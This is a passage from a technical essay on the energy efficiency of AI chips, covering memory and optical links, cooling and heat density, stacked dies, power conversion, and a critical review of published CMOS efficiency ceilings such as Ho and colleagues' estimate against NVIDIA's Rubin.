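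Cerebras avoids the size limit by using an entire silicon wafer as a single chip with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Golden and colleagues report that it moves data over 161 millimetres for 34,454 times less energy than an H100 system uses. That can't be the energy ratio, because the wire formula gives about 4 picojoules per bit for 161 millimetres, half of the 8 for a link between GPUs. The discrepancy may come from the paper's formula, which divides power by time instead of multiplying them. The wafer also draws a lot of power when idle, which further reduces its advantage. Golden and colleagues estimate that it has to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s.

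More DRAM can save energy even without reducing the energy per read, because it lets chips reuse more data. Karfakis and colleagues modelled the training of a 70-billion-weight model on 64 A100s. Doubling each chip's memory saved 28% of the energy, mainly because the chips could store intermediate results instead of recomputing them and could split the model less finely. With the software settings unchanged, no hardware upgrade they tried saved more than 6%.

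For the same reason, using the memory with the lowest energy per bit improves overall efficiency by less than the difference in energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues compared HBM with GDDR7, a graphics memory that sits on the circuit board and uses 18.5 picojoules per bit in total, 41% more than HBM. At fast reply speeds, HBM produced only 12 to 15% more tokens per joule. Flash memory offers much more capacity, but *FlashAccel* reports that reading it takes 8 picojoules per bit even with hybrid bonding, 2.7 times the paper's figure for HBM3E.

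### Co-packaged optics

Light travels through an optical fibre with very little loss, so sending data further takes hardly any more energy. Ahmad and colleagues describe a transceiver from the chip company Marvell that sends data over 40 kilometres using 3.7 picojoules per bit, not counting its optical components. In a shorter link, most of the energy goes to converting the signal and carrying it electrically between the chip and the transceiver, which usually plugs into the front of the machine.

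Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path from many centimetres to a few millimetres or centimetres. According to NVIDIA's 2025 figures for its network switches, this cuts the power for each connection of 1.6 × 10^12 bits a second from 30 watts to 9, or from about 19 picojoules per bit to about 6. Replacing HBM with stacked memory would save less energy per bit.

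The effect on the whole system is still small, because far fewer bits travel between racks than between memory and processor. If each Rubin has one such connection to a network with two layers of switches, the network needs four transceivers per GPU, three of them at switches. Co-packaging those three saves 63 watts, or 2% of the 3,150 watts that each GPU uses in a rack at full power.

Within a rack, reach and bandwidth are stronger reasons to use optics than energy savings, since electrical links between GPUs already take only about 8 picojoules per bit. Energy savings could become a stronger reason if manufacturers put the optical converter on the interposer, where connecting it to the processor could take about 0.3 picojoules per bit. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to take at least a few more years.

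## Heat removal and power density

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the transistors overheat unless that heat is removed. Cooling therefore limits how much computing a given area of chip can do per second, but it has little effect on how much computing the chip does per joule. The most operations per second that a square centimetre can perform is its FLOP/J multiplied by the watts that cooling can remove from it. If chips ran too hot, a data centre could spread the same work over more silicon at about the same FLOP/J.

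Heat affects efficiency indirectly. It limits how closely designers can pack logic and memory, and it makes transistors leak more current. Cooling equipment and power converters also use electricity.

### From the transistor to the coolant

The temperature difference across a flat layer of material equals the heat flux (watts per square centimetre) times the layer's thermal resistance, which is its thickness divided by its conductivity. A full-thickness silicon chip is about 0.078 centimetres thick and conducts about 1.2 watts per centimetre per degree when warm, so its thermal resistance is about 0.065 °C·cm²/W. A flux of 100 W/cm² therefore makes the transistors about 6.5°C hotter than the back of the chip. The heat then crosses a thermal paste, often a metal lid, and the wall of a cooler before it reaches the water or air, and each layer adds to the total resistance.

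The Rubin has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the chip. Their combined area is about 17.2 square centimetres, so 1,800 watts gives a heat flux of 105 W/cm², and the unofficial 2,300 watts gives 134 W/cm². The H100's flux is about 86 W/cm². The processor's own flux is slightly lower in all three cases, because the memory stacks beside it release some of the heat.

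NVIDIA supplies the Rubin with water at 45°C. *DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design tool for chips with stacked memory, uses 85°C as a safe temperature and 95°C as the hard limit. With a limit of 85°C, the transistors can be at most 40°C hotter than the water. At 134 W/cm², the total thermal resistance between the transistors and the water can therefore be at most 40/134, or 0.30 °C·cm²/W.

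*In-Package Direct-on-Chip Liquid Cooling with Lid-Compatible Manifold* (Electronics Cooling, 2025) gives heat fluxes for AI chips of up to about 200 W/cm² overall and about 1,000 W/cm² at the hottest points. Small hotspots are less dangerous than the higher figure suggests, because heat also spreads sideways through the silicon. On thick silicon, the centre of a round hotspot is hotter than its surroundings by roughly the flux times the spot's radius, divided by silicon's thermal conductivity. At 1,000 W/cm², the difference is about 8°C for a radius of 0.1 millimetres and about 40°C for a radius of 0.5 millimetres.

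### Air, water and boiling liquids

In 2011 the National Research Council called 130 watts the physical limit for air-cooling a processor. NVIDIA later exceeded that limit with air-cooled servers containing 700-watt H100s, which use larger chips and much larger heat sinks. Air cooling becomes impractical at the level of the rack. A cubic metre of air absorbs only about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, so a 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack would need 12.6 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 15°C. Water warming by 10°C would remove the same heat at 5.4 litres a second. The rack is entirely liquid-cooled and has no fans.

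A cold plate is a metal block with water channels that sits on top of the chip. Removing the layers between the water and the silicon lowers the thermal resistance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* describes a TSMC cooler that runs water directly over the silicon. With 40°C water at 10 litres a minute, it removes more than 3,000 watts from a test package, at up to 250 W/cm². The water warms by only about 4°C, so nearly all the temperature difference is between the chip and the water.

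Microchannels carry the water through grooves in the back of the chip itself. Electronics For You's *Three-Layer Microfluidic Device Cools Small Electronics* describes a Peking University device in which tiny jets feed such channels. The chip warmed by at most 65°C at 1,000 W/cm². The table compares these methods, assuming an 85°C limit where the source gives only a heat flux.

| Cooling method | Resistance (°C·cm²/W) | Heat flux for a 40°C rise (W/cm²) |
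|---|---|---|
| Cold plate, as the Rubin requires at 2,300 watts | 0.30 | 134 |
| Water on bare silicon, TSMC | 0.18 | 220 |
| Water jets on a small heater, Electronics Cooling | 0.125 | 320 |
| Jet-fed microchannels, Peking University | 0.065 | 615 |

The results in the last two rows come from small test devices and may not apply to a full-size chip. The jet cooler used 2.5 litres of water a minute on one square centimetre. At that rate, a Rubin would need 43 litres a minute. Microsoft has tested channels etched into silicon on a GPU, and they reduced the largest temperature rise by 65% compared with a cold plate. This implies a third of the cold plate's thermal resistance, or about 0.1 °C·cm²/W if the cold plate was as good as the Rubin's.

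Pumping takes very little energy. Babar (2025), in *Next-Gen Cooling*, reports that the Peking device can remove 3,000 W/cm² using 0.9 W/cm² of pumping power, or 0.03% of the heat. The ratio of heat removed to pumping power quoted elsewhere for the same device, 13,000, must come from a less demanding test. But its designers intended it for power electronics, which tolerate higher temperatures than processors do, so 3,000 W/cm² is not realistic for an AI chip.

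Immersion cooling puts the whole circuit board in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In the two-phase version, the liquid boils on the hot parts and the vapour carries the heat away. Above a certain heat flux, near 20 W/cm² for typical fluids on a plain surface, the vapour forms an insulating film. A Rubin would therefore need a larger boiling surface, called a boiler plate, with about seven times the area of its dies. Packaging symposium slides published by IEEE (2023) rate both ordinary cold plates and two-phase immersion with boiler plates above air cooling. Immersion makes it simpler to cool everything else on the board, but it has no clear advantage over cold plates for the processor.

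### Stacked chips

Stacking shortens the wires between circuits but forces the heat of several layers out through the same area. Suppose N layers of logic each release a heat flux q, and a cooler on top has resistance r. The heat of all N layers crosses the cooler. The lowest interface between layers carries the heat of one layer, the next carries the heat of two, and so on up to N − 1. If each interface has resistance s, the bottom layer is hotter than the water by

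q × (N r + s N(N − 1)/2)

A bonded layer has a thermal resistance of about 0.04 °C·cm²/W, nearly all of it from the bond. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Belgian research centre imec, assumes that the bond is 13 micrometres of a material that conducts heat about one-thirtieth as well as silicon. The table applies the formula to the cold plate and the microchannels above.

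| Layers of logic | Temperature rise at 100 W/cm² per layer, cold plate | Most heat the stack can release for a 40°C rise, cold plate (W/cm²) | The same with microchannels (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30°C | 133 | 615 |
| 2 | 64°C | 125 | 470 |
| 4 | 144°C | 111 | 320 |
| 8 | 352°C | 91 | 195 |

With a cold plate, four stacked layers of logic together can release slightly less heat than one layer, so each has to run at about a fifth of the power. Stacking logic therefore gives no more computing per square centimetre unless the shorter wires also cut the energy per operation. Better coolers on top help less as the stack grows, because the interfaces inside it become the main obstacle to heat flow. Tall stacks of highly active logic would need water channels between the layers, and these take up space that the vertical connections also need.

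Memory is easier to stack than logic because it releases less heat, but the processor's heat still has to pass through it. For a tile of one square centimetre, Mo and colleagues fit a thermal resistance of 0.56 + 0.01m °C/W, where m is the number of DRAM layers. A 100-watt tile is therefore 60°C hotter than its surroundings with four layers and 68°C hotter with twelve. Keeping the rise at 60°C with twelve layers requires cutting the power to 88 watts, which lowers the clock speed by only about 5% in their model.

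Imec's simulations of a full-size GPU are much less favourable. *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2025) describes a design with four stacks of twelve DRAM dies on top of the processor and the cooler above them. The GPU peaked at 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the same memory sat beside it. Imec's results probably differ from those of Mo and colleagues partly because imec's model includes the processor's hotspots, while their formula gives one temperature for a whole tile. The industry's specification requires DRAM to stay below 95°C (*A3D-MoE*, 2025), so imec's first design would not work.

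Imec then lowered the peak temperature to 70.8°C by merging the memory stacks, improving the silicon that conducts heat around them, cooling the package from both sides and halving the GPU's clock speed. The slower clock alone lowered the peak from 120°C to below 100°C, but made training steps take 28% longer. Imec still counts the design as an improvement because it does more work per unit of package area, though that doesn't establish a gain in FLOP/J.

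Chen, Lofrano and colleagues tried turning the DRAM dies on edge, with slabs of silicon, copper or diamond between them to conduct heat upwards. At equal capacity, the version with silicon slabs peaked at 103.4°C, which is still too hot for DRAM, while flat dies peaked at 121.7°C. Copper and diamond lowered the peak by tens of degrees, and a stack 5 millimetres tall with diamond slabs peaked at 86.9°C. Replacing its large dies with smaller ones, which are easier to make, raised the peak to 91.5°C.

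In simulations by Mo and colleagues, taller or denser stacks hardly shortened training, because arithmetic already limited its speed. The 3-millimetre stack, the shortest they tried, did about as well as hotter designs with up to three times its capacity. Designers therefore have little reason to push stacking to its thermal limit for training. Generating text depends much more on memory, and many of the fastest simulated designs for it exceeded 85°C.

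### Dark silicon

Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay off, or run slowly, to keep the rest within its heat limit. It results from the end of Dennard scaling. If a new generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area but lowers the energy per switch by only a factor of 1.4, heat flux rises 1.4-fold at the same clock speed and activity. With a fixed heat limit, only 71% of the new chip can run at full speed. After five such generations, the share is 19%.

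Chips have not gone that dark, partly because cooling improved and transistor density rose more slowly than this. Still, a Rubin could not come close to using all its transistors at once. If each of the 336 billion used 31 attojoules in every cycle at the H100's clock speed, the chip would release 19 kilowatts, or 1,100 W/cm², not counting the wires. Much of the gap between that figure and the real one exists because transistors normally switch in only about 10% of cycles. This normal idling does not count as dark silicon, which includes only blocks that designers deliberately keep off or slow.

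Dark silicon wastes area, but it wastes little energy if the chip cuts power to idle blocks. It can even raise FLOP/J because, as *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) explains, designers fill the area with specialised circuits and switch on only the one that suits the task. The extra silicon adds to the chip's cost and to the emissions from manufacturing.

### Leakage, cooling and power conversion

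Transistors become less efficient as they heat up because they leak more current. By the formula for off-state current, with a threshold of 0.3 volts and α of 1.3, leakage is 2.4 times as high at 100°C as at 60°C. The true increase is larger, because heat also lowers the threshold. If leakage made up 10% of the power at 60°C, a 2.4-fold increase would raise total power by 14% and lower FLOP/J by 12%. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), a proposal for data centres in space, predicts that chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation will have to stay below about 80°C to benefit from their higher computation per watt.

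Keeping chips cooler can require more electricity elsewhere. Cooling water can release its heat to the outside air without refrigeration only if it is warmer than the air. To supply 20°C water on a 35°C day, even a perfect refrigerator would use electricity equal to 5% of the heat it removes, and real ones use several times as much. NVIDIA's 45°C water often makes refrigeration unnecessary. But it leaves a temperature difference of 40 degrees between the chip and the water, compared with 60 degrees for 25°C water, so the same cold plate can remove a third less heat per square centimetre.

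*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts cooling at up to 10 to 20% of a data centre's power. The server maker Supermicro plans for a similar overall margin. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, whose 16 racks can draw 3.6 megawatts. The remaining 27% has to cover cooling and everything else outside those racks.

Power conversion wastes energy too. The grid delivers alternating current at thousands of volts. Song and colleagues trace how converters lower it to, for example, 480 volts, change it to direct current at 800 volts, then step that down to 48, 12 and finally about 1 volt. If each of those five steps lost 2%, the chip would receive 90% of the electricity. Higher voltages inside the building reduce cable losses by lowering the current. A 227-kilowatt rack needs about 4,700 amperes at 48 volts but 284 at 800 volts.

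Power is hardest to deliver over the last few centimetres, because 2,300 watts at 0.7 volts is about 3,300 amperes. A path with a resistance of only 10 millionths of an ohm would waste 109 watts. At the same power, halving the supply voltage would quadruple that loss, offsetting a little of what low-voltage logic saves. To reduce the loss, chipmakers are moving power wires to the back of the chip, and converter makers are placing the last converter directly under the chip.

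All these savings are small compared with a possible 200-fold improvement in the chip. Eliminating all 30 megawatts of overhead in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt budget would raise the site's efficiency by a factor of 1.43, which is the most that cutting overhead could achieve.

### When heat would become the limit

Heat becomes the main constraint on a flat chip when designers can add circuits to an area faster than they can reduce the energy per operation. The microchannel figure of 615 W/cm² is 4.6 times the Rubin's highest estimated heat flux, so better cooling could handle an increase of that size. Transistor density now rises slowly, and voltage and wires are likely to limit FLOP/J well before flat chips reach the microchannel figure.

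*Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) gives an average power density of about 300 W/cm² for stacked AI chips, more than the cold plate or the TSMC cooler in the table above can remove. In these stacks, heat can stop designers from shortening wires any further. The loss of efficiency would be greatest for work that reads a lot of memory per operation, such as generating quick replies for a few users.

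Operators can also reduce heat by running chips more slowly. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, switching power falls with the cube of the speed and the energy per operation with its square. At 80% of full speed, a chip uses 51% of the power and 64% of the energy per operation, ignoring leakage, but the operator needs 25% more chips for the same output. As with lower voltages, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity saved. For each H100 in the original system, they would cost $7,500 at 2023 prices, while the electricity savings would be about $1,100 over five years.

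NVIDIA seems to have done the opposite with Rubin. Tom's Hardware linked the reported rise from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to higher clock speeds and more memory bandwidth. If all the extra power went into the clock, the cube rule would give about 9% more speed for 18% more energy per operation. A company with a fixed grid connection might prefer to run its chips more slowly. At 80% speed, it could power almost twice as many chips and get 56% more computing from the same megawatts, if it could afford the extra chips.

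## Estimates of the ceiling

Published estimates of how efficient CMOS chips can become differ by a factor of several hundred. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 4.7 × 10^15 FP4/J, about 240 times what a Rubin chip achieves. In the same year, Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, said conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten from its limits. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts and how much it assumes designers can change.

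### How the best-known model works

Ho and colleagues add two energies for each 4-bit operation, one for transistors and one for wires:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

Q_S is the energy of one transistor switch, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. C_L is wire capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The ceiling is 1/E. Each parameter has a range.

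| Parameter | Low end | High end | Source of the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S | 0.03 aJ (7 kT) | 1 aJ (240 kT) | Earlier estimates of the least a switch can use, slightly widened |
| N_T | 30 | 3,000 | A minimal multiplier; the same with tenfold overhead and nearly every transistor switching |
| C_L | 20 pF/m | 200 pF/m | A tenfold improvement; today's wires |
| L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the narrowest conceivable transistor; five times the gate pitch planned for 2037 |
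| N | 30 | 3,000 | One wire for each transistor that switches |
| V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Somewhat below the voltage of least energy; the industry's roadmap |

The model repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and calculates E each time. The draws are log-uniform, so N_T is as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. C_L, L and V may depend on one another in ways the paper does not specify, so the model also gives the parameters a random correlation and reverses its direction half the time. Ho and colleagues admit this is ad hoc, but think treating every parameter as independent would make the result look too certain.

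The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way. Dividing by 16 to convert from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers gives 2.9 × 10^14 FP16/J, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate a 50% chance that progress stops before a 207-fold improvement. In their summary of the paper, they give the remaining improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold, about one standard deviation on each side.

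The estimate applies only to chips that are digital, represent data as electric charge, erase information as they work and keep memory separate from logic. It also excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wires. An analogue chip, or one that computes inside its memory, could therefore exceed the ceiling without contradicting the estimate.

### The midpoint case

The geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the product of its two ends) gives a case that is easy to work by hand. Each transistor uses 0.17 attojoules per switch, and 300 of them switch per operation, for a total of 52 attojoules. Each switch also charges 49 nanometres of wire at 63 picofarads per metre, a capacitance of 3.1 attofarads. At 0.245 volts, CV² for that wire is 0.185 attojoules, so 300 wires take 55 attojoules. The whole operation uses 107 attojoules, so the ceiling is 9.3 × 10^15 FP4/J,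 or about 10^16.

The published figure is half of this because E is the sum of two energies. The larger one makes up most of the total in any draw, and when both vary widely, at least one is often large.

Comparing the midpoint with current chips shows where the improvement would have to come from. At 0.7 volts, each switch of a current transistor uses 55 attojoules, of which 31 go to the transistor itself and about 24 to its 240 nanometres of wire. A Rubin GPU drawing 1,800 watts uses 51 femtojoules per FP4 operation, enough for about 940 such switches.

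| Parameter | Today | Midpoint | Reduction in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor energy per switch | 31 aJ | 0.17 aJ | 180× |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 200 pF/m | 63 pF/m | 3.2× |
| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9× |
| Supply voltage (squared, for wires) | 0.7 V | 0.245 V | 8.2× |
| Transistor and wire together | 55 aJ | 0.36 aJ | 150× |
| Switches per operation | 940 | 300 | 3.1× |

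Nearly all the headroom comes from a 150-fold reduction in the energy per switch, with only a factor of 3 from simpler circuits. Using 300 switches per operation looks achievable, because NVIDIA's test chip for 4-bit integers would use about 24 femtojoules per operation at 0.7 volts, enough for about 450 switches at today's energies, although half of its inputs were zero. The 150-fold reduction is much harder to justify from existing hardware.

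### Does the arithmetic hold up?

The paper gives a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J for the efficiency limit set by wires alone, but its own input values give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The printed bounds result from multiplying by the voltage instead of its square. With the least favourable values, the wires use 2 × 10^-10 × 190 × 10^-9 × 3,000 × 0.6², or 4.1 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, which gives the corrected lower bound of 2.4 × 10^13. The paper's discussion of leakage uses about 10^19 for the best case, which agrees with the corrected upper bound.

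This mistake does not seem to affect the main result. Drawing all six parameters independently and using V² gives a geometric mean of roughly 5 × 10^15 FP4/J, close to the published value. Using V instead would give about half that.

### Noise and leakage

The range for Q_S is probably too low for a reliable chip. At the midpoint, a transistor and its wire together use 86 kT per switch, but only about one eighth of that, a barrier of 11 kT, protects the bit from thermal noise. A barrier that low fails about once in 50,000 switches. With 300 switches per operation, roughly one operation in 160 would go wrong, which is far too often for the circuits that handle addresses and instructions. A barrier high enough to keep errors rare in a large chip requires 550 kT for each transistor and its wire, which lowers the midpoint ceiling from 9.3 × 10^15 to 1.5 × 10^15 FP4/J.

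The model also treats Q_S and V as separate parameters, although a transistor's switching energy is its capacitance times V². A switch that uses 0.17 attojoules at 0.245 volts must have a capacitance of about 2.9 attofarads, 1/22 of today's 64 attofarads. If designers had to keep the supply at 0.5 volts, the model would raise only the wires' energy, which lowers the ceiling to 3.5 × 10^15. Raising the transistor's energy as well lowers it to 2.2 × 10^15.

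Ho and colleagues' estimate is also higher because it leaves out leakage. They justify this with a prediction that FinFETs could eventually leak as little as 3 × 10^-15 amperes each, which at 0.1 volts is only 2.4 × 10^-5 watts for a chip with 80 billion transistors. But a transistor that leaks so little is also extremely slow at that voltage. Even an ideal one carries only 46 times as much current when on as when off, so its on current would be 1.4 × 10^-13 amperes. Charging 3 attofarads to 0.1 volts would then take about 2 microseconds, and a clock cycle of 30 gate delays would take about 60 microseconds. The chip would run at 16 kilohertz, over 100,000 times slower than an H100.

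Faster transistors at the same voltage must leak more. By the rough calculation used earlier to find the lowest-energy voltage, leakage adds about a quarter to the energy at 0.245 volts but exceeds the switching energy below about 0.2 volts. Almost two fifths of the model's draws use a voltage below 0.2 volts. Raising the low end of the model's voltage range to 0.2 volts would reduce the midpoint ceiling by about a third. Leakage matters most for the model's highest estimates, which depend on very low voltages.

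Short-circuit current, which flows briefly while both transistors of an inverter conduct, is a smaller omission. Ho and colleagues estimate that including it would change the result by a factor of 1.5 at most.

### Wires outside the arithmetic unit

L covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. At the midpoint values for voltage and wire capacitance, moving a 4-bit number one millimetre takes 3.8 femtojoules, 35 times the energy of the operation itself, although a matrix unit can spread this energy over many operations. Ho and colleagues recognise that real processors need longer wires, and they use the arithmetic unit to get an optimistic bound.

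Memory is a bigger problem. If a chip multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in FP4, and each input and output number crosses the link to HBM once, the chip does about 2,730 operations per number. At 6.5 picojoules per bit, the modelled figure for HBM4, reading or writing a number takes 26 picojoules, or 9.5 femtojoules per operation. That is 45 times the energy of an operation at the published ceiling, and it would limit the chip to about 10^14 FP4/J even if arithmetic used no energy. Memory that used 1 picojoule per bit in total would raise this limit to 7 × 10^14 FP4/J. Getting closer to the ceiling would require holding much larger matrices on the chip.

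The 207-fold figure overstates how much a complete chip could improve, because the H100's 700 watts include its memory and its links to other chips, while the ceiling covers only the arithmetic unit.

The most favourable draws for wires also describe chips that would be hard to build. They combine a tenfold reduction in capacitance per metre, which requires wires to be further apart, with transistors only 2.5 nanometres wide, which would pack the wires far more tightly than today.

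### Choices that lower the estimate

Some of the model's choices make its result too low. The high ends for voltage and wire length come from an industry plan for 2037, and nothing in physics requires progress to stop there. Number formats shorter than 4 bits could save some energy, and dividing by 16 to convert to FP16 probably lowers the result too much.

The table changes one part of the midpoint case at a time, except in the last row.

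| Change to the midpoint case | Ceiling (FP4/J) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3 × 10^15 |
| 30 switches and wires per operation | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| Today's wire capacitance per metre | 4.4 × 10^15 |
| 0.5 volts, transistors and wires | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| 550 kT for each transistor and its wire | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| 3,000 switches and wires per operation | 9.3 × 10^14 |
| Today's wire capacitance, with the length and voltage planned for 2037 | 2.4 × 10^14 |

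The number of switches is the largest source of uncertainty because it multiplies both energies. The last row has the lowest ceiling, even though it assumes a transistor that uses 1/180 as much energy as today's. If wires improve only as much as the industry plans, better transistors will improve efficiency very little.

### Headroom over Vera Rubin

Updating the 207-fold figure to 2026 requires a ceiling for each number format. The squared rule gives ceilings of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule in FP4, 1.2 × 10^15 in FP8 and 2.9 × 10^14 in FP16. The table shows these ceilings divided by NVIDIA's dense ratings for the Rubin.

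| What the power figure covers | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins | 340× | 170× | 180× |
| Rubin chip at 1,800 watts | 240× | 120× | 130× |
| Rubin chip at 2,300 watts | 310× | 150× | 170× |

The headroom is largest in FP4 because halving the length of a number quadruples the calculated ceiling, but going from FP8 to FP4 only doubles the Rubin's speed. Going from FP16 to FP8 makes the Rubin 4.4 times faster, so those two formats have nearly the same headroom. Part of the 340-fold figure may therefore come from the rule that halving a number's length quadruples the ceiling.

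The 207-fold figure is for a chip without its cooling or power supply, so it is comparable to the second and third rows. In FP16, the remaining possible efficiency gain has fallen from 207-fold to 130- or 170-fold in four years.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, mixes number formats when estimating how much hardware can improve. It combines the 4-bit ceiling with an assumed electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the current price, to get about 10^24 operations per dollar. Spread over ten years, that is 10^23 operations per year per dollar, 100,000 times the model's starting value of 10^18. But the starting value matches a $30,000 H100 running in FP16, so a factor of 16 in the model's potential growth comes only from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

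### Estimates that start from planned transistors

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, base their estimate on the transistors the industry plans to build. They count the energy of a logic node, which includes a gate's output, its wiring and the inputs of the gates it drives. This energy is 30 to 40 times that of the gate's transistor channels.

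According to the industry's 2022 roadmap, the energy of a node will fall only by half between 2022 and 2037, from about 490 attojoules to 240. Frank and Edwards think that perhaps another factor of 4 remains before thermal noise causes trouble. Together these give a factor of 8, which they round to about 10. They conclude with a range of 2 to 12, depending on how far the voltage can fall. Reaching 12 would mean running the transistors of 2037 at 0.245 volts, which would cut the energy of a node to 40 attojoules.

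That voltage, 0.245 volts, is the midpoint of the range that Ho and colleagues use, so the two estimates must differ because of capacitance. At that voltage, 40 attojoules corresponds to about 670 attofarads per node, while Ho and colleagues' midpoint case has 6 attofarads for a transistor and its wire. Part of this 110-fold gap arises because one estimate is per node and the other is per transistor, and a node drives several transistors. For example, an inverter connected to three others drives six transistors.

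The rest depends on how much narrower transistors could become. Frank and Edwards use the roadmap's dimensions and have not yet optimised the widths. A modern transistor may have three silicon sheets, each 40 nanometres wide. Replacing them with a single 15-nanometre sheet would cut the gate capacitance by about a factor of 8. The transistor would carry less current, which is acceptable only if its wires also become much shorter. The factor of 10 is therefore a better estimate of what planned processes can deliver than of what CMOS physics permits.

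Frank and Edwards also find that conventional logic could use only 9.8 attojoules per node, one-fiftieth of the 2022 figure, if it ran slowly at about half the threshold voltage. They doubt that this would work, because the energy in each channel would be well within the range where noise causes errors. Noise sets their limit, and it is also the reason for the reliability correction to the model of Ho and colleagues.

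A device-level estimate also leaves out gains from better circuit design. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022. Transistors improved efficiency by a factor of 200 and system design by a factor of 208, for a combined factor of about 41,600. AI chips have already made much of the possible gain from design by using short number formats and large matrix instructions, so another design gain of that size seems unlikely.

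For whole operations, Frank and Edwards suggest that the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic is close to the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires, roughly 29 femtojoules by their estimate. A Rubin at 1,800 watts uses 103 femtojoules per FP8 operation, only 3.6 times as much. This limit deserves less weight than the calculation for logic nodes because the slides do not derive it from circuits and the brain estimate depends on uncertain synapse counts and firing rates.

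*A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, an earlier paper by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues (2016), used a different limit and put computers at 100 to 10,000 times a thermodynamic minimum of about kT per logic operation. That minimum leaves out the extra energy needed for reliable operation. With a limit of 100 kT per operation, the gap would be a factor of 1 to 100, which is consistent with Frank's later factor of 10.

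### The industry's roadmap

The roadmap that Frank and Edwards use forecasts what manufacturers will need, so it is not a physical limit. Its device chapter in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) covers mass production over a 15-year horizon. New materials or transistor designs could change the roadmap.

Even so, the roadmap shows that the industry expects little efficiency improvement from ordinary scaling. In the 2022 edition, the amount of logic switching a given area could perform rises 14.6-fold by 2037, while efficiency only doubles. Using all of that capacity would require about seven times as much power per square centimetre. Frank and Edwards round this up to eight, which would turn a 700-watt chip into a 5,600-watt one. To keep power constant, a processor core running at 3.18 gigahertz would have to slow to 440 megahertz. In *Advanced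 Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi plot the switching energy of transistors since the 1980s alongside the 2024 edition's predictions, and conclude that physical limits and stray capacitance have slowed gains in speed and energy.

### Sandia's energy scale

In September 2026, Mamaluy and colleagues, most of whom also work at Sandia, compared the energies of AI computing on a single scale. A multiply-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in its logic circuits alone, and an operation on a complete system of GPUs or similar chips uses 10 to 100 picojoules.

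The system figure is far higher than Rubin's ratings imply. At those ratings, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site uses 0.071 picojoules per FP4 operation and 0.63 per FP16 operation. The system figure is 140 to 1,400 times the FP4 value and 16 to 160 times the FP16 value. Counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two explains a factor of 2, and the building's overhead explains a factor of at most 1.5. Most of the gap must come from the number format and how busy the chips are.

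Scientific supercomputers use 64-bit numbers. Frontier performs 52 × 10^9 operations per joule, or 19 picojoules per operation, which is within Sandia's range. Under the squared rule, going from 64 bits to 4 divides the energy by 256, giving 0.075 picojoules, almost the same as the Rubin site. The match is partly luck, but it shows that number format alone can account for a gap of this size. AI chips also reach Sandia's range when they are mostly waiting for memory, as an H100 is when it generates text for a single user.

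The figures for logic are old as well, because they come from Mark Horowitz's 2014 table.

These differences matter because Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware that goes beyond digital CMOS. They argue that better digital switches alone cannot reach this range, since even the most efficient 8-bit multiply-add only just reaches its upper end. A Rubin chip already uses about 102 femtojoules per 4-bit multiply-add, including the energy used by its memory and everything else on the package. Ho and colleagues calculate an efficiency ceiling of 0.4 femtojoules per multiply-add, which is below the entire range. The two papers agree more closely on the underlying physics. At 100 kT per switch, a multiply-add that needs 3,000 switches would use 1.2 femtojoules, plus the energy of the wires.

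*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at about 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules in FP4 and 3.4 in FP16, so the 100-femtojoule figure cannot be their estimate of the limit. The Rubin already uses less than 100 femtojoules per FP4 operation, at 51 for the chip and 71 for the site. In FP16 it still uses more than 100.

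### A limit based on transistor size

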